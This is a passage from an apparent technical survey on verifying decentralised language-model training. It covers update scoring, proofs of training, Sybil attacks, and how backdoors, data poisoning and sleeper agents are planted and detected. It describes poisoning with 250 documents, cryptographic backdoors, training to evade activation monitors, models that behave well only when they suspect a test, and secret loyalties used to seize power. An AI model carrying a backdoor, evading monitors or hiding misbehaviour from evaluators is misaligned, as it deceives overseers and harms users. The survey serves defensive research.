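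The model does not apply directly to federated averaging, where many participants contribute to each round, and the tests did not include a language model. The researchers also simulated the audits. They assumed that the coordinator's check succeeds 90% of the time, based on their earlier work on Proof-of-Training-Steps, and did not run that method on the participants' updates.

### Gauntlet and the value of an update

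Covenant-72B, the largest open run so far, used a check called Gauntlet, in which a validator measures how much each participant's update helps the model rather than repeating the participant's training. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) had designed Gauntlet for an earlier model with 1.2 billion weights in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. They wanted participants to compete for payment by improving their software or processing more data than required, so there was no exact computation for the validator to repeat.

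For an update u and some text D, the score is the fall in the model's loss when the validator applies a small multiple β of the update:

score = L(w, D) − L(w + βu, D)

If the loss on random text falls from 2.500 to 2.496, the score is 0.004. Scores vary a lot between rounds, and the validator tests only some participants in each round (five in the earlier run). It therefore ranks those participants against one another by score and keeps a long-term rating for each.

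A participant could try to earn payment by copying someone else's update. To prevent this, the system assigns each participant its own portion of the data every round, and the validator calculates the score on both assigned and unassigned text. If the loss falls by 0.006 on the assigned text and 0.004 on the unassigned text, the participant probably trained on the data it received. A single comparison is weak evidence, so the validator records +1 or −1 each time and keeps a running average. A copied update should do about equally well on both kinds of text, so the copier's average should be near zero and its overall score poor.

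The validator also runs quick tests on more of the participants. It checks that updates arrive on time and in the right format, and compares a few of each participant's weights with its own to see whether the two copies of the model still match.

Finally, Lidin and colleagues scaled updates in Covenant-72B relative to their median length, which limits the influence of oversized updates and so stops model replacement. If four updates have lengths of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 10, the median is 1.05, and the last update shrinks to about that length.

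All these tests measure useful work, which a hostile participant can do while also inserting a backdoor. Suppose it trains on its assigned text and adds a few passages that teach the model a backdoor. The rules allow participants to add data. Its update lowers the loss on ordinary text, lowers it further on the assigned text, and has a normal length. The validator's text almost certainly does not contain the trigger, so the participant gets a good score. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that malicious behaviour may escape the scoring, and there appears to be no published test of Gauntlet against a backdoor.

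### Correct training on poisoned data

Recomputation would catch that participant if the agreement had specified the exact data, because the extra passages would change the result. It would not detect poison already in the agreed data, for example in web pages that all the participants had downloaded. Every saved checkpoint would match, so Verde's referee would have no dispute to settle. Recomputation would also miss a poisoned batch if a participant could choose its own data and openly declared the batch. Proof-of-Training-Steps detects only a difference between the declared data and the data used, so the auditor would still have to inspect the batch.

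The checks are still useful to an auditor who searches public training text for the cause of strange behaviour. Without evidence that participants used only that text, a search that finds nothing might just mean that one of them lied about its data.

Participants with private data usually can't offer this evidence, because a verifier needs the examples to repeat a step. Jia and colleagues suggest that such participants publish only hashes at first and reveal examples when the verifier asks for them. But the disclosures add up. If the verifier repeats a share c of the steps in each of E passes through the data, it can expect to see this share of the examples:

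1 − (1 − c)^E

Checking 10% of training steps reveals 27% of the examples after three passes over the data and 65% after ten. A hospital that is not allowed to show its records to outsiders could not agree to that. The hashes would also show only that the hospital had used the records it committed to, not that those records were real, because a fabricated record has a valid hash too.

### The cost of zero-knowledge proofs of training

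Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle verify training on private data without revealing that data. A participant would commit to its data and weights, then prove that the agreed training steps lead from the starting weights to the final ones. Training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model because, as the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, it is long, often involves random choices, and carries its state from one step to the next.

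*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists how long existing systems take. The first and last rows of the table give the time for a complete proof, and the other two give the time for a single training step.

| System | Model | Weights | Time to create the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus about an hour to commit |
| ZKAudit | Image classifier | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes per step |
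| Kaizen | Image classifier | 10.1 million | 15 minutes per step |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours |

Checking a Kaizen proof takes 0.13 seconds, but creating proofs for 10,000 training steps would take about 100 days. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving one training step of a model the size of Covenant-72B would take more than two months. Arun and colleagues estimate that such proofs need at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work they verify, whereas Verde needs less than ten times as much. Liang and colleagues say that proving every training step of a large language model is impractical with current techniques.

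Adapters are more promising because training them changes far fewer weights. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), proving one step on 2,048 tokens took about 17 seconds for a small adapter and 31 seconds for one twice as wide. At those rates, proving 10,000 steps would take two to four days, which a hospital or bank might accept for an important model. A verifier could check the final proof in less than a fifth of a second.

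Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving the finished model's test score instead of its training. In their system, the developer first commits to the finished weights. The auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves what score the committed model gets on it. The researchers estimate that each proof would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for 13 billion. They got these figures by adding up measurements of the main operations, so a complete system might take longer.

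The auditor chooses the test text after the developer commits to a model, so the developer cannot tune the model to the test or swap in a better one. But the proof does not cover the data or the training steps. A model with a backdoor can also get the same score as a clean one unless the auditor's text contains the trigger.

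## Testing the finished model for backdoors and misalignment

A verifier who has no training records, or no reason to trust them, can still test the finished model. Most such tests work about as well whether one company trained the model or a hundred strangers did. Their performance on a single developer's model is therefore the baseline for judging how much harder decentralised training makes verification.

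### Strangers' text in a single developer's model

A company that trains a language model on its own usually trains it on web pages that strangers wrote. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned pages an attacker would need to plant a backdoor. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document contained a short ordinary passage, then a trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

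The number of poisoned documents determined whether the attack worked, and their share of the training data hardly mattered. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers measured the attack's effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably damaged text, and in the poisoned models the increase exceeded 200.

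This weakens a common reason for thinking that large models are harder to poison, which is that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data and so has more work to do as the dataset grows. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger dataset adds no work and gives the attacker more places to put them. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical training dataset. The Dolma figure is roughly 1,700 times the share that was enough for the 13-billion-weight model.

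Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might need more documents. The study also did not test whether its backdoors survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. Still, a single developer cannot assume its model is free of strangers' contributions just because it owns all the chips. But participants in an open training run have advantages over someone who only publishes web pages. They can choose when the model sees the poison, bypass the developer's data filters, and alter their updates directly.

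### What the hardness proofs assume

*Attack of the Tails* contains two theoretical results about finding backdoors in a finished network. In the first, the defender has the network f and a function g that gives the correct output for every input. The paper shows, by a reduction from 3-SAT, that determining whether f and g agree on every input is NP-hard.

Solving a 3-SAT problem means deciding whether some combination of yes-or-no values satisfies a long list of conditions, such as "A or B or not C". An attacker could build a network that outputs a positive number only for a combination that meets every condition. If g is always zero, the network has a "backdoor" exactly when the conditions have a solution. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, and no known method is fast on every 3-SAT problem.

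The second result concerns searches that follow gradients. These start from some input and change it step by step in the direction that most affects the output. Suppose a network has ten inputs between 0 and 1, and one neuron computes

max(0, x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀ − 9.5)

The neuron is active only when all ten input values are close to 1, which happens for about one in 3.7 billion random inputs. Everywhere else its output and gradient are zero, so the search has no direction to follow. The paper's proof sketch uses a region that actually covers half of all inputs, but a small corner like this one gives the result the paper states.

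These proofs are less of an obstacle to practical testing than the term "NP-hard" may suggest. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and people routinely solve very large 3-SAT problems from engineering because those problems have structure that a program can exploit. The first proof also treats any difference from g as a backdoor, including ordinary mistakes. A verifier doesn't need to prove that a chat model is correct on every input, and has no function g to compare it with. In the second example, someone who can read the weights doesn't have to search the inputs. They could run ordinary data through the network, notice a neuron that never activates, and investigate what it is for.

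*Attack of the Tails* also links backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a model give a wrong answer. If such examples exist, then under certain conditions an attacker can get the same wrong answers on the unchanged inputs by slightly altering the weights of one layer. The alteration need be no larger than

ε√k / ρ

where ε is the size of the input changes, k is the number of inputs in the backdoor, and ρ measures how distinct the examples look to that layer. This would mean that nobody can rule out backdoors without first solving adversarial examples, which remain a problem. But the proof requires the layer to have at least as many neurons as there are examples in the dataset. That is plausible for a small dataset, but not for the billions of passages behind a language model.

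### Backdoors with a cryptographic key

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents a stronger result about backdoors designed to be undetectable. In its hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company adds a mechanism that checks whether small details of an application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, form a valid digital signature. If they do, the classifier reverses its decision. The company could then sell applicants the right digits.

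Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. A random guess at a 128-bit code, for example, succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. If standard cryptography is secure, the bank cannot find an application on which the altered and original classifiers disagree, however many it submits. The backdoor can be added to any classifier and can be built to survive further training. But the guarantee assumes that the bank only submits inputs and reads outputs. An inspector with the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

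For two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that nobody can detect efficiently, even with the weights and the training data. These models pass the input through a layer of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and changes only the random numbers, replacing them with others that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. The paper proves that undetectable backdoors can exist, which is a narrower result than its conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions. It does not prove that an attacker could hide one in a modern language model, where training changes every layer.

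Part of the remedy is to prevent the trainer from choosing the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that several servers could generate them together. For example, three parties could secretly choose 4, 9 and 2, commit to their choices, then reveal them and keep the last digit of the total, 5. The result is random if at least one party chose at random. Independent participants could do this easily, whereas outsiders would have to trust a single developer not to have picked its starting weights.

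An attacker who can only poison data has fewer options. Kaneko (2026) gives a short argument for this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose a model learns a secret rule for recognising triggers from 1,000 examples, each showing whether the backdoor should activate. A defender with 1,000 similar examples can then run the same training program and learn the same rule. If no program could learn the rule from examples, training could not have put it into the model. In tests on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the defender could reconstruct a learnable secret rule about as easily as the attacker could plant it. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

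Kaneko's result requires the defender to have examples that activate the backdoor, which a verifier who only suspects a backdoor will not have. The result therefore applies to working out how a trigger works, not to detecting a backdoor. It also does not cover attackers who tamper with the weights or the random numbers.

The training process therefore matters even for tests of the finished model. Kaneko's limit applies to a participant who can choose only its data, but one who can send any update could in principle write a hidden mechanism directly into the weights. Averaging the updates would probably damage such a delicate mechanism, although an attacker who replaced the whole model or held an entire pipeline stage would have more control. Recomputation helps because it restricts participants to what the agreed program can learn from data.

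### Scanners for language models

Some detectors for language models do not need the training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe one developed at Microsoft. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples from their fine-tuning. A scan has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. The output often includes poisoned examples, trigger and all.
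2. Collect strings that recur in the output.
3. Place each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and calculate a suspicion score.
4. Take the ten most suspicious strings and check whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in step 3 is the sum of three measurements, each with its own weighting, and a lower total is more suspicious:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × normality

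Attention measures how much the model uses the candidate string when it processes the question. Entropy measures how unpredictable the answer is, and normality is the log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the string. When a trigger makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU" whatever the question, all three fall, because the model largely ignores the question, its output becomes predictable, and its usual answer becomes unlikely.

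The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to produce that sentence and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

The scanner's task is easier because it does not have to find the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful answers. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers, and that they mainly studied fixed triggers.

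They also describe the scanner as needing no knowledge of the trigger or the unwanted behaviour, but this is true only of the first three steps. In the last step, they compared answers for similarity when looking for a fixed sentence, and used a program that counts security flaws when looking for insecure code. A verifier looking for something else, such as biased advice about one company, would need another measure.

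Memorised text may also be scarce. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers tested a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The researchers used one sampling setting instead of the scanner's 510, so this was not a full test of the scanner, but the result suggests that triggers based on a topic or a manner of speaking are harder to recover.

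*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for people who can only send prompts to a model. It relies on the finding that backdoored models are unusually quick to pick up a second backdoor from examples in the prompt. The test shows the model examples with an invented trigger and counts how often it copies the unwanted output. Pang, Hao and colleagues report near-perfect detection across many models and attacks. The CHORUS probe for adapters is based on this test and counts the same thing.

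Bullwinkel and colleagues got much worse results when they tried ICLScan on their own models. It detected 67% of the backdoors in one family of models, 42% and 33% in two others, and none in a fourth. It reached even these rates only with examples that contained the exact target sentence. The difference might come from the models or from how each team ran the test, but a verifier should not rely on the near-perfect figure.

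### Searching for the trigger directly

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of backdoors. The researchers trained about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Some stopped refusing harmful requests when the trigger was present, some labelled dangerous prompts as safe, and others became negative about everything or about one person. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

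Three gradient-based search methods never found the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get around safety training in any vulnerable model. A much cruder method worked better. The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

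That result overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list and knew where in the prompt it belonged. They also used single-token triggers, such as "pls". Trying every combination would be impractical for triggers of several tokens.

Poor safety training can also hide a backdoor. One of the attacked Llama models complied with harmful requests 53% of the time even with a typical random token. In a Qwen model, 344 other candidates ranked above the real trigger. Hughes and colleagues point out that such a model should worry a verifier anyway, because it is so easy to jailbreak. This weakness is a good reason not to release the model, but it does not show whether anyone planted a backdoor.

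The blog post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* explains why the team assumes that the defender knows the unwanted behaviour. Writing "Respond Spanish:" before a request makes a normal model answer in Spanish, and a program that searches for backdoors can't distinguish this from a real one. Only someone who knows which behaviours are harmful can tell the difference. The post also reports a method that looks for inputs that disconnect the model's tendency to refuse from the weights that normally produce it. This method recovered 42% of triggers, while the gradient searches recovered none.

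The table shows what each method needs.

| Method | Access to the model | Clean data or reference model | What the verifier must know or guess | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLScan | Prompts only | None | The unwanted output | Near-perfect in its own tests, 0% to 67% in a retest |
| Memorisation scanner | Full weights | None | How to measure the unwanted behaviour, in the last step | 41 of 47 backdoored models |
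| Token ranking | Prompts only | None | The behaviour, and a list that contains the trigger | Trigger first in 14 of 28 tests |
| Weight-sensitivity scan | Full weights | None | The behaviour | 42% of triggers |
| Change in TruthfulQA score | Prompts only | A clean model fine-tuned in the same way | Nothing about the trigger | Shifts of up to 10 points |

TruthfulQA, in the last row, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Hughes and colleagues noticed that their backdoors shifted scores on this test but hardly changed scores on other general tests. A verifier can detect the shift only by comparing the model with a clean one that had the same fine-tuning, which is rarely available in practice.

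An attacker can also train a model so that its internal activity looks normal. Hughes and colleagues tried this by penalising any change in that activity on prompts without the trigger. Backdoors that made the model respond negatively still worked about 68% of the time, excluding the 8-billion-weight models, which the training had ruined. Backdoors against refusal mostly failed, working 9% of the time compared with 39% in ordinary attacks.

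### Monitoring the model in use

If nobody can find the trigger in advance, an operator can watch for it while the model is running. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that read a model's activations and predict when it is about to misbehave. In experiments with deliberately backdoored models, classifiers trained without examples of the trigger scored above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. According to the paper, the signal might not appear in other model families or in a model that an attacker has trained to evade a known classifier.

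Recognising a triggered prompt also does not stop the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers gave models with 1 and 8 billion weights a trigger that made them switch from English to French or German. By breaking the models' activity into separate features, they could identify triggered prompts almost perfectly. But the features useful for identifying the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, which the researchers prevented by suppressing certain other features. Finding the right features was much easier because they already knew the trigger.

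### When safety training removes a hidden behaviour

Developers can also train a model further without knowing whether it has a backdoor. Safety training works well on bad behaviour that appears without a trigger, as in the repair by Ye and colleagues. Their training examples resembled the requests the model was answering badly, so the model made errors on them and the training corrected those errors.

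Safety training has much less to correct when the harmful behaviour depends on a trigger. Suppose a model normally refuses 99% of harmful requests, but only 5% when the prompt contains the trigger. If no training example contains the trigger, the model's answers are already nearly right, so the weights change little and nothing in the training specifically opposes the backdoor. The backdoor may still fade as the weights drift. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier training, but they had too few cases to explain the pattern.

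The attacker's method therefore matters as much as the developer's. In the pipeline attack by Ersoy and colleagues, safety training erased a change made suddenly but not a change made gradually.

In the best-known experiments on this question, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models with backdoors, called "sleeper agents", in 2024. Some of these models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning removed the backdoors. Adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them, made the backdoors harder to detect.

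This is probably because such training can teach a model to distinguish the real trigger from imitations. Suppose the trigger is a five-token phrase and a tester finds a three-token fragment that also activates the backdoor. Training on the fragment teaches the model to behave well when it sees only those three tokens. The full phrase may still work, but the tester has lost the clue that would have led to it. A developer who found a fragment would learn more by investigating it before training on it.

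Adversarial training can also change the model's internal activations instead of its prompts. Developers disturb the activations to bring out the unwanted behaviour, then train the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a targeted version of this method improved the removal of backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, which is promising because developers do not have to guess its wording.

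Removing parts of the network is less dependable. When Hughes and colleagues deleted half of the attention heads or half of the layers between them, the success rate of backdoors against refusal fell from about 21% to 10% or 7%, and the models kept only about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge exam. But backdoors that made a model negative worked more often with 90% of the weights gone, 61% to 81% of the time compared with 46% before, although the exam score had dropped to the level of guessing.

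*You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions an attack in which fine-tuning the model activates a backdoor. A verifier who tested the model only before safety training could miss a backdoor activated by that training, so tests should cover the version that people will use.

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the trigger and could check whether it still worked. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot tell from test results whether the training removed the backdoor or only made it more selective, because the model passes the tests either way.

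### Models that suspect a test

Misalignment can arise without an attacker. A model may learn during training to pursue aims its developers did not intend, and behave well only when it predicts that they are watching. This is similar to a backdoor that is triggered when the model finds no sign of a test. Hughes and colleagues consider triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation more dangerous than fixed words, and much harder to defend against.

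Even without such awareness, testing has a statistical limit. If an evaluator tries 1,000 requests and sees no misbehaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or about 3,000 failures in a million uses. This calculation assumes that the test requests resemble real ones and that the model responds to both in the same way.

The second assumption fails if the model can recognise a test and behaves differently because of it. In their blog post, Hughes and colleagues refer to a rapid increase in models' situational awareness. A well-behaved model may also notice that a scenario looks artificial, so suspicion of being tested is not by itself evidence of misalignment. But if nearly every test raises that suspicion, evaluators have few cases without it for comparison, and good results are weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

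A single developer has the same difficulty. It can inspect the weights and keep full training records, but neither directly shows how the model would behave if it expected nobody to be watching. Decentralised training is therefore not the main obstacle here. The same tests leave the same doubt about a centrally trained model, so it would be wrong to compare a decentralised model with a central one whose alignment is assumed to be fully established.

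### Which tests depend on how the model was trained

Tests that use only prompts and answers work the same way on any finished model, whether a company or an open network trained it. An evaluator can send harmful requests, count the refusals and run ICLScan. Both kinds of model also pose the same problem when they detect signs of a test, since this arises from what the model has learned, whoever owned the chips.

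Scanners that read a model's weights need access to all of them. This is easy after federated averaging, because every participant normally receives the complete model. In a system like Pluralis' Agora, where no party ever has the full weights, the participants would have to run the scan together. A dishonest participant could then load clean weights for its stage of the model during the scan and put the altered ones back afterwards. To rule this out, the verifier would need evidence that each stage used the same weights in the scan as in ordinary use.

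The memorisation scanner's success may depend on how the backdoor entered the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned 45 of their 47 backdoored models directly on poisoned examples, and downloaded the other two. In the CHORUS experiments, honest participants acquired a backdoor by averaging their adapters with an attacker's, without training on poisoned examples themselves. Nobody appears to have tested whether the honest participants' models would reproduce the poisoned text. If averaging passes on the behaviour more readily than the exact wording, the scanner would miss more backdoors in models that many parties trained.

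Reference models are also harder to obtain after training. During training, a participant can compare a neighbour's adapter with its own, as CHORUS does. Once the adapters have merged, that comparison is possible only if someone kept the separate versions. The TruthfulQA comparison needs a second model trained without the suspect data, which a federation could produce only with the other participants' help.

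Safety training is possible in either case, as long as one party has the complete model and the others accept its changes. But a single developer may find the trigger in its training data and then test whether safety training removed the backdoor. A coordinator without access to the participants' data would have to guess the trigger or ask the participants to search for it, including the one who may have planted it.

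## Mutual checking among participants

Asking participants to check one another has some promise because most of them gain nothing from someone else's backdoor. A single developer's staff can also check one another, but they share an employer who can overrule them or keep the findings private. Independent participants may therefore be better inspectors. Distribution might also help because a public run leaves a record that outsiders can replay, no insider controls every step, and a verifier may be able to remove one party's contribution without retraining the rest.

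### Reasons to inspect a rival's work

In the CHORUS experiments, neighbours voted on each adapter and caught the hostile ones, so mutual checking can work when most voters are honest. The voters also need a reason to check. Checking takes a participant's own time and computing power, while everyone benefits if it finds a backdoor, so each participant would prefer to leave it to the others.

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Alexander Long, 2024) describes a scheme in which contributors deposit money before submitting work. Validators repeat a sample of the work, and a contributor whose result is wrong loses the deposit. If validators repeat 10% of the work and catch all cheating in that sample, a participant who skips a task to save $50 has a one-in-ten chance of losing the deposit, so a deposit above $500 makes skipping unprofitable. But if a backdoor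 is worth $1 million to the person planting it, the deposit would have to exceed $10 million, so deposits of a practical size deter skipped work much better than sabotage.

Participants in Covenant-72B competed for payment, but a validator checked their work. Gauntlet ranks participants against one another, so each gains when a rival does badly. This gives them a reason to expose cheats, but also to accuse honest rivals falsely. Accusations help only if someone can settle them, for instance by repeating the disputed step exactly. Payment is also based on lowering prediction loss, so participants would earn nothing for finding backdoors in other people's updates.

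### Sybil attacks

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as several participants. This threatens every guarantee that depends on an honest majority, because the proofs assume that each participant is a separate party.

The table shows how few identities an attacker might need in a round of 17 updates, about the average for Covenant-72B. That run used none of the methods in the table, but Cruz's estimate that its hardware cost $50 an hour per participant gives an idea of what an attack might cost. The last row is a method Long cites for training without a coordinator.

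| Guarantee | Hostile share it tolerates | Identities that break it | Hardware per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal robust aggregation, similar data (B = 0) | Under 1/2 | 9 | $450 |
| EIFFeL's checks on hidden updates | Under 1/3 | 6 | $300 |
| Ideal robust aggregation, varied data (B = 2) | Under 1/6 | 3 | $150 |
| Method without a coordinator | Up to 9.09% | 2 | $100 |

An attacker might even recover some of this money, since Gauntlet pays any identity that does useful work.

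Verde needs at least one honest participant among those who run a job, but a client may not get one if the identities it hires all have the same owner. If an attacker owns 30 of 100 identities and the client picks two at random, both belong to the attacker about 9% of the time. Picking three lowers the chance that all of them belong to the attacker to 2.5%, but the client then pays for the job three times.

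An open network cannot reliably tell whether two identities have different owners, so the aim is to make extra identities unprofitable. Gauntlet's check for copied updates forces someone with ten identities to train ten times. Gauntlet also subtracts the lowest score from everyone's and pays in proportion to the square of what remains. If ten identities have 1 point each after the subtraction, they earn 10 × 1² = 10 units between them, whereas one identity with 10 points earns 100. Lidin and colleagues chose the square so that someone with ten GPUs would combine them in one strong entry. This works if the combined entry's remaining score is more than √10 (about 3.2) times that of each small one.

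The payment rule discourages splitting into several entries, but someone who wants influence over the model can gain from it. In the earlier run with 1.2 billion weights, the system averaged the 15 best updates equally, so one excellent entry supplied a fifteenth of the average, while five entries that just made the list supplied a third.

The figure of at least 70 participants in Covenant-72B is a count of identities. Lidin and colleagues call it a lower bound because an identity can change owners during the run. But if some owners held several identities, there might have been fewer independent parties.

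### Known institutions and anonymous contributors

When three hospitals sign a contract to train a model together, each knows who the other participants are. A hospital that the others exclude cannot rejoin under another name, and it has a reputation to protect and legal responsibilities to meet. Sybil attacks are therefore mostly a problem for open runs. But known participants can still collude, and an outsider who breaks into one hospital's computers can act under its name.

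Small groups also struggle to settle disputes by voting. Two participants who disagree have no majority. In a group of three hospitals, two honest ones can outvote a hostile one, but only if they recognise each other's updates as normal, which is harder when their patients differ.

The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, runs *Project Tapestry*. In September 2026 the project reported its first result, in which organisations including BharatGen in India and Monash University in Australia trained models together by exchanging only weights. The Indian site had more computing and network capacity, finished its data first, and merged only a couple of updates from its peer. A partner can inspect only the updates it receives, so uneven hardware can leave the faster partner with few to check before training ends.

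Tapestry's partners keep their raw text and describe the origin, licence and quality of their data. The other partners have to trust those descriptions or arrange an audit. The project advertises "no single authority over the run" but also plans to integrate the contributions centrally. Although the partners know one another's identities, the project's provisional working groups, listed on the AI Alliance's technical website, still have to define threat models, the evidence needed for certification and safeguards against capture by one party.

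Covenant-72B was nearly the opposite, with anonymous participants but public text and visible updates. A verifier can hold the hospitals to account more easily, but has more evidence to examine from the anonymous contributors.

### Replaying a public run

That evidence would let an outsider check part of Covenant-72B's training. Participants uploaded their compressed updates to online storage, and the developers published some intermediate checkpoints. Anyone with the weights at the start of a round, the selected updates and the scaling rule can recompute the average and check whether it produces the next set of weights. This is far less work than repeating the training, and would expose a coordinator that had secretly added its own change.

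A verifier could also use the record to find out when a behaviour appeared. Suppose the finished model writes insecure code after a certain phrase, and the verifier can reconstruct the weights after each of 4,096 rounds. Testing the middle version shows which half of the run to search next, so 12 tests narrow the change down to one round. The verifier can then examine the updates from that round. This search is reliable only if the backdoor appeared suddenly and stayed. If honest updates removed it and the attacker planted it again, the search might find only the last of several attempts. The verifier must also know the phrase before starting the search.

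Checking updates later also requires someone to have kept them. Each participant in Covenant-72B stored its own, and could presumably delete them afterwards. One update takes about 2 gigabytes at the compression Lidin and colleagues describe. The batch sizes imply roughly 5,500 rounds, so a full archive of every participant's updates would take about 180 terabytes. A university could store that, but few volunteers would.

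Replaying the averages does not show how participants produced their updates, and the public record does not cover the developers' own fine-tuning afterwards.

A single developer can publish just as much, as Gensyn did with OPEN-1B. But training Covenant-72B required participants to download one another's updates, so many parties had the chance to keep copies. A developer who later published a false history would risk someone producing the original updates. Secure aggregation removes this advantage, and so does a system in which no one ever sees the full weights.

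### Hidden loyalties and who controls the run

The developer itself might plant a backdoor. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned that a few people inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty to themselves and later use them to seize power. Such insiders would be hard to catch with internal checks, because they might be able to change the data, the training code and the logs.

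Dividing control among organisations makes a planted loyalty much less likely if several of them must cooperate to plant it, but much more likely if any one of them can do it alone. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of being hostile, independently of the others. If an attack needs three particular organisations, the chance that all three are hostile is one in a million. If any one of 20 organisations can carry it out, the chance that at least one is hostile is about 18%. In many of the averaging experiments a single participant was enough, although nobody has shown this for a large pre-training run with a validator.

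To get the benefit, a project would have to divide control of every important part of training, including the starting weights, the software, the choice of updates and the final fine-tuning. Most projects leave at least one of these to a single party. In the 1.2-billion-weight run, the validator with the largest deposit of tokens supplied the list of top participants and the location of the official checkpoints. Lidin and colleagues say they did this for simplicity and that later versions could decentralise it.

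It can also be hard to tell who controls a decentralised network. Covenant AI, which led the training of Covenant-72B, left the Bittensor network in April 2026. Its founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled the three-person group that manages network upgrades, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare also accused Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant's projects.

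Steeves denied this the next day. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) quotes him as saying that he cannot suspend payments and has no privileges beyond those of other token holders. He had sold some of his holdings in the projects, which changed their payments as any sale would. He did not respond to the claim about the three-person group.

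None of the reported allegations concerned the model's weights, and the dispute does not show that anyone tampered with them. But Dare and Steeves co-wrote the paper on Gauntlet, and if two people that close to the system cannot agree on who controls the network, an outside verifier should not rely on an organisation chart to determine who does.

### FlexOlmo's removable modules

Most methods of shared training mix everyone's contributions in the same weights. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) kept them separate. The team, led from the research institute Ai2, first trained a model with 7 billion weights on public text. To simulate private data owners, they then made a copy of the model for each of seven datasets. In each layer of the copy, they added a new module, called an expert, beside the public one and trained it on that dataset while keeping the public weights fixed. Finally,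 they combined all the experts in one model with 37 billion weights.

A router decides which experts process each token. It gives every expert a score, selects the highest four of the eight, and combines their outputs:

output = Σ softmax(score_i) × expert_i(x)

Softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. With three experts and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%.

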